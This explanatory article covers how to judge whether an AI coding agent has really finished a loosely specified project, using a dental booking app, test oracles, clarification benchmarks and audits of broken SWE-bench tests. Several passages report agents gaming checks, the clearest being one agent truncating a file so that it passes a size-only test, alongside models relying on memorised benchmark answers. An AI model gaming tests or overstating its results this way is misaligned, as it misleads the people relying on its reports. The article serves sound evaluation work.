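# Deciding whether an AI agent has actually finished an underspecified software project

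## What "finished" means when the request is loose

Judging a software project built by an AI agent means finding out whether the program meets the client's needs, and how well. Software buyers have long done this with human suppliers by trying the product before accepting it. An AI agent can write tens of thousands of lines of code from a request of a few sentences and then report that the work is done. The evaluator, who may be the client, a developer working for the client or a researcher comparing agents, has to find out whether that report is true.

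### What a coding agent hands over

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that runs in a loop and uses tools to read and write files, run commands and tests, and look up documentation. It continues until it achieves a goal or meets a stopping condition, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Well-known examples include OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Such agents do a great deal of ordinary programming. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who counted over 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) made by five leading agents in more than 61,000 repositories within six months.

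*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype that runs in a loop. On each turn, the agent sends the model its standing instructions, the task, and a record of the tools used so far with their outputs. The model then either calls another tool or gives a final response, which goes to the user and ends the loop. If the agent reaches a limit on the number of turns first, it stops with an error. A final response therefore shows that the model stopped calling tools, but it doesn't show that the software works.

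The client ends up with the code, a running program, the agent's closing report on its work, and a log of the agent's actions. For a large project, nobody can realistically read all of this. Suppose the code is 40,000 lines long and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading the code alone would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The log may be even longer because it includes the output of the commands the agent ran.

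Reading the code would not settle whether the project is finished, because the client's intention is not in the code. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024), a standard reference for the profession, points out that an engineer who receives undocumented software can learn what it does by running it, stepping through it or analysing the code. It is harder to learn what the software is *intended* to do, and a defect is a difference between what it does and what it is intended to do.

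### Three gaps in a request

A request is underspecified when it does not settle how the software should behave in some possible situation, even if everything it says is correct. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), a study of the documents that govern how devices exchange messages, describes such texts as omitting a case or allowing several incompatible readings of it. A client's two-sentence request leaves far more unsettled than these long technical documents do.

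Suppose a dental practice sends an agent this request: "We need a web app where patients can book appointments. Our staff should be able to see the day's schedule."

The request leaves out some of what the practice needs. For example, it has no rule against booking two patients with the same dentist at the same time, probably because nobody at the practice would think to write that down. The IEEE Computer Society counts this kind of incompleteness as one of the two main requirements problems in real projects, and notes that many requirements are tacit.

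The other main problem on its list is ambiguity, which here comes from the word "book". It could mean that the patient picks a time and the appointment is fixed, or that the patient requests a time and a receptionist confirms it later. Both are normal ways to run a practice, and an app built for one will annoy a practice that wanted the other.

The client is happy to leave other choices open. This practice, for example, does not mind whether staff see the schedule as a list or a grid. The Society's checklist for a good requirement helps identify these choices. One of its criteria is that a requirement should be binding, meaning that the client is willing to pay for it and unwilling to do without it. If the practice would pay nothing extra to get a grid instead of a list, an evaluator should not fail the app for showing a list.

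Researchers who study unclear requests usually leave this last kind out. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark (standard set of tasks) for comparing how well AI agents ask for clarification, takes clear coding problems and makes them unclear by removing the goal, omitting necessary constraints or substituting vague terms. The right answer for each gap is known because it was in the original text, but a dental practice's request has no fuller original.

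The effect of a gap in a request depends on what is missing or unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents working from a full request with agents working from versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were missing or ambiguous. With an unclear goal, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the full request, partly because some agents paused to ask for information. With missing constraints, the completion rate was half a percentage point higher, but every completed run failed the checks for the omitted constraint. The rule against double booking is a constraint of this sort. An agent that never thinks of it can build a booking page, see it work and report success, and the problem will not appear until two patients try to book the same time.

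An unclear instruction usually affects a small area when an agent fixes one fault in an existing program, but *ICAE-Bench* (2026) observes that when an agent builds from nothing, a missing requirement can affect the architecture, the public interfaces, the tests and the handling of unusual cases. If "book" means a request that awaits approval, for example, the dental app needs a status for each appointment, a screen where staff approve it, a way to tell the patient, and a rule on whether a pending request blocks the slot.

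To judge the app, the evaluator has to write down what the two sentences leave out. In this example, that produces a list of 20 must-have and 10 desirable criteria. Each criterion is a single statement about the delivered software that an evaluator can judge true or false independently of the others. If the software fails any must-have criterion, the project is not finished.

### Verification, validation and acceptance

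Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the software matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves the need that prompted the request. The IEEE Computer Society describes the difference as building the product correctly versus building the right product.

Software built from a two-sentence request can easily pass verification and fail validation. The agent has to invent a detailed specification to write any code, and it might decide that every appointment lasts 30 minutes. Software that follows that decision passes verification, but it fails validation if the practice needs 90 minutes for a root canal. Verifying the software against the client's own two sentences does not help much either, because a page where patients choose times and a page that lists the bookings would satisfy both sentences, even if the software allowed double bookings.

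The Society's guide is slightly inconsistent about validation. It explains validation as fitness for the intended purpose, then quotes a formal definition under which validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements". The difference hardly matters for a project with a thorough written specification, but checking the dental app only against specified requirements would defeat most of the purpose of validation. The guide's definition of quality is more useful here because it covers "stated and implied needs".

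The client's side makes these checks during acceptance testing, which tests whether the delivered software does what the client needs. ISTQB, an international body that sets qualifications for testers, defines it in its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* as formal testing with respect to user needs, requirements and business processes, to determine whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria. The IEEE Computer Society adds that end users generally run these tests or take part in them. An acceptance test can be no better than its criteria. If there are twenty criteria and none of them covers the 90-minute root canal, the diary software can pass all twenty and still be unusable.

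### The oracle problem

A test does something to the software and compares the response with the right one. The source of the right response is called the oracle, and it can be an expected value written into the test, a reference program, or a person. Finding an oracle is often harder than running the test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, points out that researchers made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but none of those advances supplied the expected behaviour to check the results against.

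In the dental app, a script can easily book ten o'clock on Tuesday for one patient and then try to book it for another. Most people would expect the app to refuse the second booking, but some practices deliberately double-book because they expect one patient not to turn up. The two-sentence request doesn't cover this case, so there is no basis for passing or failing the app on it until somebody at the practice decides which behavior is right.

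Barr and colleagues give the problem a precise form. Let *a* be a test run, meaning an action together with the observed response. Let G(*a*) be true when the behaviour really is right, and D(*a*) be true when the oracle accepts it. Then:

- the oracle is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so that everything it accepts is right;
- the oracle is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is right.

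An oracle can be sound by rejecting every run, or complete by accepting every run, but neither kind is useful. In general, no test oracle is both sound and complete. G is also an ideal that nobody has access to outside trivial cases. D doesn't have to give a verdict on every run, and when it gives none, the evaluator has to record the test as inconclusive.

The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, relies on a formal specification, which the dental practice does not have. Another 245 derive the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation; the practice's paper diary might serve in a small way. A further 76 use implicit oracles, which are general knowledge that applies to nearly any program, for instance that a crash is a fault. These take little effort to apply, and in one study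 of web applications that the survey reports, 60 per cent showed anomalies and execution failures. But an implicit oracle would not catch double booking, since an app that accepts the second patient doesn't crash.

The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. A loose request usually falls into this group, at least for the behaviour that matters most. A receptionist has the expectations and trade knowledge that the request left out, but the receptionist's time is expensive and people also make mistakes. In an experiment by Staats and colleagues, cited by Barr and colleagues, people tried to sort correct from incorrect rules that a tool had inferred from a program's behaviour, and they misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, sensibly concludes that oracles are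 heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

Barr and colleagues allow one philosophical exception, which is that the human oracle is both sound and complete if correctness is simply whatever the human judge decides. This is reasonable for the meaning of "book", which the practice does get to decide. It works less well for needs that the practice has forgotten. A receptionist may approve the app on Monday and find on Thursday that it cannot record a cancellation, but the app was already incorrect on Monday.

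### Is everything there, does it work, is it good?

The word "finished" covers several judgements, and an evaluator who mixes them will have trouble explaining the verdict.

Checking that every feature is present doesn't show that the features work. The dental app could have a booking page and a staff schedule, but a patient's ten o'clock appointment might not appear on the schedule, or might disappear after a restart. The clearest example is a stub, which is code that has a feature's name and interface but doesn't perform its function.

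The app's quality includes its speed, ease of use, security and how easily another programmer could change the code, and these are usually matters of degree. The IEEE Computer Society's guide describes the value of a property such as capacity or response time as a curve between two points. At the fail point, getting worse no longer reduces the software's value to the client, and at the perfection point, further improvement brings no benefit. A schedule that opens in one second instead of two is slightly better, but one that takes five minutes is of no use to a receptionist with a patient at the desk, even if its contents are correct. The guide also says that the exact figure in a requirement is usually arbitrary, and that software that misses it typically still has some value.

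So we can't leave all questions of quality until after the yes-or-no questions. A must-have can concern any of the three: that a schedule page exists, that it shows new bookings, or that it opens within ten seconds. The project is finished when all 20 must-haves hold. A finished app can still be mediocre, because how good it is beyond the must-haves is a separate judgement.

### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

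A false acceptance is passing a feature or project that does not meet its criteria, and a false rejection is failing one that does. The survey by Barr and colleagues calls an oracle sound if it never causes false acceptances and complete if it never causes false rejections.

A false acceptance mainly harms the client and the client's own customers. For example, two patients arrive for the same ten o'clock appointment, one goes home, and a receptionist spends the morning apologising. The IEEE Computer Society lists lost productivity, lost data and damage to reputation among the costs that customers bear when software fails after delivery, on top of the cost of repairing and retesting it. A contract with a human supplier may require whoever made the mistake to pay for the repair. An AI agent pays nothing, so the client or the developer who ran it has to pay.

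After a false rejection, whoever is paying for the build either buys another run of the agent or has a developer spend an afternoon looking for a fault that is actually in the test. Meanwhile, the practice goes without an app that was ready. A needless repair can also break something that worked. For a researcher comparing agents, a false rejection makes an agent's score too low.

False rejections are easier to notice than false acceptances, because a failed check gives people a reason to investigate and a passed one doesn't. Yet passing doesn't prove the software is free of bugs. The IEEE Computer Society repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

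Small error rates also add up over a whole project. Suppose that each of the 20 must-have checks wrongly fails correct software 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A flawless dental app then passes all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so about one in three flawless apps is rejected. Making the checks more lenient reduces false rejections but usually increases false acceptances.

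For example, a strict double-booking test that requires the exact message "This time is already taken" would fail a correct app that displays "No longer available". A lenient test that accepts any error message would pass an app that displays one but saves the second booking anyway. Checking the staff schedule afterwards for the second patient avoids both mistakes.

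## Turning a loose request into checkable criteria

The evaluator turns the dental practice's two-sentence request into 30 criteria in six steps: listing what the request states, inferring what any competent supplier would include, asking the practice about what remains, marking each criterion as a must-have or as desirable, specifying the few interfaces that tests need, and freezing the list before seeing the app. Asking the practice comes third because its time is limited, and a receptionist shouldn't have to answer questions that the evaluator could settle alone.

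### Drawing up the list

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system for auditing coding benchmarks, and its first step also works here. An AI agent splits the request into small clauses that a test can check. Some clauses are explicit, and others follow from the request and the existing program's documented behaviour. Each of the dental practice's two sentences contains only one explicit clause.

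There is no existing program to study in this case, so the evaluator has to infer the rest from how dental practices work. For instance, patients shouldn't see each other's names, and nobody would expect the practice to say so. But evaluators may mistake their own tastes for common expectations. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) faced this problem in *Implicit Intelligence* when they wrote 205 scenarios for AI assistants, each with a need that the user never mentions. A user who asks an assistant to delete old documents does not want to lose files that have no backup. For each scenario, two independent experts checked that an assistant could discover the need by looking around and that people in general would share the expectation. A scenario stayed in only if both experts agreed.

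An evaluator can do a simpler version of this by asking two people who haven't discussed the project to each list what they would expect from a booking app. Items on both lists count as inferred requirements, and the evaluator asks the practice about the rest.

A language model can help draft the list, but it will probably miss things. *SLR-Eval* (2026) gave 23 agents real design proposals from projects such as Linux and Kubernetes and compared their criticisms and revisions with those of the projects' expert reviewers. The best agent scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6 per cent of the experts' points were not matched by any agent. These proposals are much more technical than a request for a booking app, but the agents did worst on scope, rationale and high-level design decisions, which are mostly what a two-sentence request leaves open.

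The questions for the practice should be ones whose answers would change what the software does. *CONTRA* (2026) selects a coding agent's questions on this basis. With a limit of five questions, it balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than three other methods. By this standard, "Does the patient pick a time, or request one?" is a better question than "Which database would you like?", which the receptionist couldn't answer anyway. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), one model asked simulated users such detailed questions about implementation that they often went beyond what the users knew.

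Suppose the practice replies that a patient's choice of time settles the appointment at once, that it never double-books on purpose, that patients must be able to move appointments, that it wants reminders by email, and that a root canal takes 90 minutes. Eight of the 20 must-haves then look like this:

| No. | Must-have criterion | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient can book any time that the app shows as free. | Request |
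| 2 | A new booking appears on the staff schedule for its day. | Request |
| 3 | If two patients try to book the same dentist for overlapping times, the app saves only one booking. | Inference, which the practice confirmed |
| 4 | A patient can move an appointment to another free time. | Practice's answer |
| 5 | After a patient moves an appointment, other patients can book the old time. | Inference from no. 4 |
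| 6 | The app emails each patient a reminder 24 hours before the appointment. | Practice's answer |
| 7 | A patient cannot see another patient's name or appointments. | Inference |
| 8 | A root canal takes up 90 minutes of the dentist's schedule. | Practice's answer |

Rescheduling takes two rows because an app could move the appointment but leave the old time blocked. If one criterion covered both moving the appointment and freeing the old time, two evaluators could disagree about whether that app passes.

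To separate must-haves from desirable criteria, the evaluator can ask the practice about each one, "If everything else worked and this didn't, would you start using the app on Monday?" The practice would start without a button that prints the schedule, so the button is one of the 10 desirable criteria. It would not start with an app that shows patients each other's names, so keeping those names private is a must-have.

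The evaluator should also record what the practice has deliberately left open, such as whether staff see the schedule as a list or a grid, so that a later reviewer doesn't fail the app for either choice. *ICAE-Bench* applies the same principle to whole projects. Its tests constrain what the software does but let the agent choose the internal structure and even the programming language.

Tests do need some details fixed in advance. To check the reminder email without waiting until the next day, a test needs a way to set the app's clock, a mailbox where it can read what the app sends, and some invented dentists and patients. The agent has to know about these arrangements, or a correct app may fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark of 500 problems in real Python projects. OpenAI audited 138 problems that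 one of its models did not solve consistently, and in 35.5 per cent of them the tests required particular implementation details. In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. Many valid solutions had no function with that name, so they failed with an import error.

Specifying an interface can reveal a requirement, since an agent that receives mail settings will guess that the app should send mail. This does no harm if the practice just wants a working app. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent would ask about reminders should provide the mail settings only if it asks.

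Finally, the evaluator dates the list and freezes it, because somebody who has already seen an attractive calendar page may be tempted to drop a criterion that it fails. The evaluator can still write new tests for the frozen criteria. For example, the system that Yao and colleagues built inspects an agent's work and then writes tests for suspected faults, but each test has to check something that the original request requires.

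### How much clarification helps

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what an agent gains by questioning the client before it builds anything. They made 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. They started with 122 jobs that had at least eight milestones and 20 messages, and kept those they could reproduce on a local machine, without the client's accounts, and check with acceptance tests. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from the original conversations between client and freelancer. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

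The agent plays a freelancer who receives an incomplete request and some starter files. A second model plays the client and has the complete requirements. A third model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. The agent can ask as many questions as it likes, but it must end the conversation before writing any software and can't ask more questions after that.

Li and colleagues then start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, and it passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, 512 in total across the 100 tasks, and a judge model scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The runs are separate because a question can reveal a requirement. For example, an agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund learns that the software should handle refunds.

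The two cheapest of the nine models in the study also ran with no client to question, and again with the complete requirements in hand from the start:

| Model | Information | Tasks passed | Score for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No client to question | 6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Clarification before coding | 49% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.1% |
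| GLM-5.3 Flash | No client to question | 5% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Clarification before coding | 39% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 96.2% |

Luna passed 75 per cent of the tasks when it had all the information in writing, so most of its failures without a client came from missing information. It failed the remaining quarter for other reasons, which better questions would not have fixed.

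After clarification, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, at 67 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 58 to 76), followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63 per cent (53 to 72). This order is uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. Astra also helped to write the tests and reference solutions, which could conceivably have favoured it.

Astra met 88.5 per cent of the individual requirements but passed a far smaller share of the tasks, because missing a single requirement fails the whole task. The dental app likewise fails if it misses a single must-have.

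The agents also stopped asking too soon. Depending on the model, they ended the conversation when the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34 to 54 per cent of the requirements missing from the initial request. This may be partly because the simulated client is instructed to answer focused questions, but to tell an agent that asks for everything at once to pick a topic. Many real clients would talk more freely.

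Understanding a requirement made a correct implementation more likely but did not guarantee it. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34 to 68 per cent when the explanation was wrong. In one task, Luna correctly said that malformed historical data should cause an error, but its program converted an invalid empty record into a valid empty list and reported no error. Even if an agent correctly explains how double booking works, an evaluator still has to test the program by trying to book the same slot twice.

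Clarifying first worked much better than mixing questions with coding. Luna passed 49 per cent of the tasks when it clarified first and 26 per cent when it could alternate between the two. GLM-5.3 Flash dropped from 39 to 13 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest, on only indirect evidence, that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers.

Letting the agent ask more questions doesn't always help either. In an experiment in *ICAE-Bench*, one model passed 22.9 per cent of the test cases when it could ask at most 8 questions, 37.4 per cent with a limit of 16, and 34.4 per cent with a limit of 24. Putting examples of correct behaviour into the agent's workspace as files it could run helped more, raising the 37.4 per cent to 61.8. The agent could already have obtained the same examples by asking, and it uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements when it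 had the files. The dental practice could do something similar by giving the agent a sample day with three dentists, twelve bookings and the schedule that should result.

### Checking the tests themselves

All these pass rates depend on the tests being right, so Li and colleagues tried the tests on software whose correctness they already knew. For each task they had three versions:

- a reference implementation, which had to pass every test;
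- an equivalent implementation, written differently but with the same required behaviour, which also had to pass every test;
- a deliberately wrong implementation, which broke one requirement and had to fail the tests for that requirement.

The tests gave the right result for all three versions of all 100 tasks. The equivalent version protects against false rejections, because it would fail if the tests required details that the client never asked for. The wrong version protects less thoroughly against false acceptances, because it breaks only one of a task's five or so requirements. For the others, the check shows only that the tests fail on the unfinished starter files, so the tests might still miss a subtler mistake.

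An evaluator can check one criterion at a time instead of building three complete dental apps. For double booking, three versions of a small page that saves appointments are enough. One rejects the second booking with a message, another removes a time from the menu once somebody books it, and the third displays an error but saves both bookings. A good test passes the first two versions and fails the third.

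### A client who knows every answer

The client in SWE-Clar has the complete requirements from the start, but real clients often don't. Someone at the practice may never have thought about what should happen when a dentist is ill. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of real coding sessions, in which 41 per cent of the turns were pushback from a user who had expected something else. *SWE-DIVE* simulates more awkward clients, including one who gives only vague instructions and one who changes the goal halfway through. In its worked example, the agent working for the vague client fixed the fault it was supposed to fix but broke ten tests that had passed before. The pilot covers only 11 tasks, too few to measure how much such clients lower the success rate.

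In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking early, but almost a third came up later.

Some gaps are hard to notice until the work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid information from coding and database tasks and let agents ask for it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the written task. This is compatible with the advice to ask first, because the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the starter files before and between their questions. A dental practice has no files to inspect, but a rough sketch of the booking page can serve instead. A receptionist who sees a page with one button marked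 "Book" will probably ask where to enter the type of treatment, and the evaluator can add that to the list before freezing it.

SWE-Clar also leaves out design-oriented jobs because their results are hard to judge objectively, so its scores are weak evidence of whether agents can find out how a client wants software to look. Agents may be bad at this. In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), a study of AI systems that interview clients, two simple ways of prompting a model scored below 0.01 at drawing out unstated style preferences, while the paper's own structured interviewer scored 0.55. An evaluator who uses a model to draft questions for the practice should add the ones about colours, logo and text size by hand.

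### Should an unstated need count against the agent?

Suppose the agent delivers an app that sends no reminder emails. The request didn't mention them, and the agent didn't ask. Researchers disagree about whether this should count as the agent's failure.

OpenAI's audits support the view that an agent shouldn't fail for missing a requirement it could not reasonably infer. Of the 138 problems in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, 18.8 per cent had tests for functions that the description never specified. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later examined the 731 public tasks of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. The defects it counted included requirements that hidden tests enforce but that the agent could not reasonably infer. It did not count ordinary ambiguity that an agent can often resolve by reading the surrounding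 code. Similarly, when a failure concerns something that the request only vaguely implies, such as a file name containing a colon, Yao and colleagues may report a defect in the request and leave the agent's pass in place.

If nobody could have worked out a requirement, an agent can meet it only by luck or memory. OpenAI found evidence of memory, as models that had seen the SWE-bench problems during training were more likely to succeed. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from a project's release notes that the tests required but the problem statement did not. Penalising agents for missing such requirements gives an unfair advantage to models that have already seen the answer, and it means the score partly measures memory.

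Real requests have gaps. In a survey cited by *SLR-Eval*, practitioners at 109 of 228 companies put incomplete or hidden requirements among their five most important requirements problems. Trinh and colleagues argue that if a benchmark removes every gap, or offers no way to ask about one, it can't distinguish an agent that makes a lucky guess from one that would have checked. So they hid three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks with full information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

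To stop agents from simply asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues also score the questions. Precision P is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall R is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. The score combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80 per cent recall but only 8 per cent precision, so it scores 14.5 per cent.

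Older models often failed to ask clarifying questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues shortened 500 fault reports to leave out important details, and found that models almost never asked about them unless prompted. One model, Qwen 3 Coder, asked nothing even when told that questions were critical to success. When the instructions required models to ask, results improved by up to 74 per cent over working without answers. Not knowing a detail is a weak excuse if the agent could have learned it by asking one question.

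The two sides are partly talking about different situations. The agents in HiL-Bench could ask someone, while those in the benchmarks that OpenAI audited had nobody to ask. It seems reasonable to hold a missing feature against an agent only if it could have inferred the need or asked about it. An agent with nobody to ask can still state its assumptions. If it writes "I assumed that the practice phones its patients, so the app sends no emails", the practice can correct it in one sentence. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research questions for users, sorts responses to an unclear request into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and not noticing the problem.

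The app is still unfinished. The practice needs the reminders no matter who is to blame for their absence, so the evaluator should judge the project on all 20 must-haves and score the agent separately. If the agent had no chance to ask questions, its score should leave out the reminder email and the 90-minute root canal, because only the practice could have told it about them. It is less clear whether rescheduling should count toward the agent's score. The evaluator learned of it from the practice, but many people would expect any booking app to offer it, so the evaluator has to decide before seeing which agents left it out.

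## Writing acceptance tests and keeping some of them hidden

Once the list of criteria is frozen, the evaluator writes at least one acceptance test for each must-have. The agent may build the dental app in any way that meets the criteria, so a test should pass or fail an app based on whether it does the right thing, however the code is written.

### Testing through the user's interface

Patients use the booking page and receptionists use the schedule, so the tests should use those pages too. A test that calls a function inside the code can fail a correct app because the function has a different name from the one the test expects, as the `get_annotation` test did. A script that controls a web browser can instead open the booking page, choose a free time, press the button and read the result, relying only on what a patient can see.

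*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for and fix bugs, has a useful rule for its hidden tests: any reasonable fix should pass. For example, a test can insist on particular words in an error message only if the software has promised its users those words. Four reviewers checked the tests for 50 of the bugs. All four approved the tests for 47 bugs, and all but one approved the tests for each of the rest.

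The evaluator also has to decide what to check after the button press. In one benchmark task that Yao and colleagues examined, the software had to produce a compressed snapshot, but the test only checked that one file was shorter than another. An agent cut the end off a valid file to make it short enough, which corrupted it. A test that decompressed the file would have caught this. Similarly, after the dental app shows its confirmation message, a test should open the staff schedule, find the appointment, restart the app and check that the appointment is still there.

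Some tests should combine features, because real patients use them together. For example, one patient books a root canal and moves it to Thursday, and then another patient books the original time. This sequence involves five of the must-haves in the table above, so the evaluator can't tell from a failure alone which of them is at fault. Tests of one feature at a time are therefore still worth having.

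The program that runs the tests can be wrong as well. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of what tests can show about changes to code. In one of them, correcting the program that read the test logs was enough on its own to change the verdict on 64 submissions to one version of SWE-bench and 79 to another. In an older experiment, a modified PHP interpreter helped to determine its own test results. The evaluator should therefore run the tests from outside the app, keep the log of each one, and record a skipped test as having no result.

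### Where the right answers come from

Every test needs an oracle, and a two-sentence request rules some of them out.

The simplest check compares the result with an expected value that the evaluator writes into the test. For example, if a dental practice has said that a root canal takes 90 minutes and a patient books one for 10:00, the schedule should show the dentist as busy until 11:30. This works only if somebody at the practice has supplied the answer or would obviously agree with it.

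A reference program can supply thousands of answers with little effort. The evaluator gives the same inputs to the reference and to the agent's software and compares the results. But a reference also contains arbitrary choices. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, PatchDiff, of 877 code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. On generated inputs, 260 behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the reference is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove the software is wrong.

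The dental practice has no reference program. If it were replacing an old booking system, the evaluator could compare the new system with the old one, but the old one would probably have quirks the practice wants to get rid of.

Several independent programs can sometimes replace a trusted one. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) takes the expected output for programming-contest problems from the agreement of independent solutions that the contest has already accepted. When those solutions disagree, slow but simple programs determine the answer, and a separate check removes inputs that the problem statement doesn't allow. An evaluator could also ask three agents to build the dental app and compare the results. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than it is for contest problems, since all three might assume that every appointment lasts 30 minutes. Any disagreement would be more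 informative, because it would give the evaluator a question to ask the practice.

The oracle that best survives a loose request is a property that must hold whatever the users do. Suppose one appointment runs from *s*₁ to *e*₁ and another, with the same dentist, runs from *s*₂ to *e*₂. They overlap exactly when

*s*₁ < *e*₂ and *s*₂ < *e*₁.

No two saved appointments with the same dentist should ever satisfy both inequalities. A script can make thousands of random bookings and changes and check this after each one, without anyone working out what the correct schedule would be. It can also check that moving an appointment leaves the total number of appointments unchanged.

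A property on its own can be too easy to satisfy. An app that refuses every booking never double-books anyone, so the evaluator also needs a test with an expected value, which checks that a patient can book a free time. Implicit oracles such as crashes can catch many faults in some kinds of software. Opad, a tool that Wu and colleagues discuss, checked only for crashes and memory errors and still rejected 321 of 427 faulty code changes. Such a tool would probably find much less in a booking app written in JavaScript or Python, because those languages manage memory automatically.

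Yao and colleagues use both the request and the reference as oracles. A test that a model writes from the request alone may contain a wrong expectation, and one written from the reference alone may fail software over a harmless difference. So they count a test against an agent only if it checks something the request requires, the reference passes and the agent's software fails. An evaluator without a reference can get some of the same protection by asking a receptionist to confirm the expected result before running the test.

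### Tests that are too strict or too loose

Tests that are too strict cause false rejections. OpenAI found many such tests when it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems, or about 82. Tests tied to implementation details, which OpenAI calls "narrow", affected 35.5 per cent of the problems, and tests of unspecified functions, or "wide" tests, affected 18.8 per cent. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

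These tests are also too strict, so the word "wide" is a little misleading. In one example, a developer had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function at once. The benchmark's description covered only one of them, but its tests covered all three, so models often fixed that one and failed on the other two.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a model had trouble solving. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be flawed. Selecting problems this way also made loose tests hard to find, because a model tends to pass them, and the reviewers then never see those problems.

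OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates this second audit to 8 July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. The two reviews differed most over loose tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents and the researcher.

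A blog post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had already criticised the benchmark the day after OpenAI first recommended it. Its author used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that lenient tests were very common. A random sample is better than a sample of failures for finding such tests. One task required a web forum to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another task, a test wrongly required the operator "is not one of" to return false for a number that was not on the list.

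Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 agent runs that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and found that 1,545 of them, or 34.4 per cent, broke a requirement of the task. The share was 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5 per cent on DeepSWE, whose developers had written new tests specifically to avoid such false acceptances. AI models wrote the study's additional tests and decided which requirements each task implied, so the exact figures depend on how those models interpreted the tasks. Still, it seems clear that some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests fail correct software and others pass broken software, and the overall score doesn't show which runs were misjudged.

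*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) measures a test suite's strength by the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject, and suggests starting from the failures the suite should catch. For rescheduling, the evaluator might imagine an app that leaves the old time blocked, one that shows the patient on both days, and one that sends the reminder for the old date, then write a test for each. Li and colleagues similarly used deliberately wrong programs to check the tests in SWE-Clar.

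Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. Wu and colleagues point out that if the software stays the same and must pass every test, an extra test can only reduce the number of programs that pass. A mistaken test therefore adds false rejections and never removes any. SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, reviewed its additions and found that in 53 of the 500 problems, some new tests were tied to how the original developer had fixed the fault. The project revised or removed those tests.

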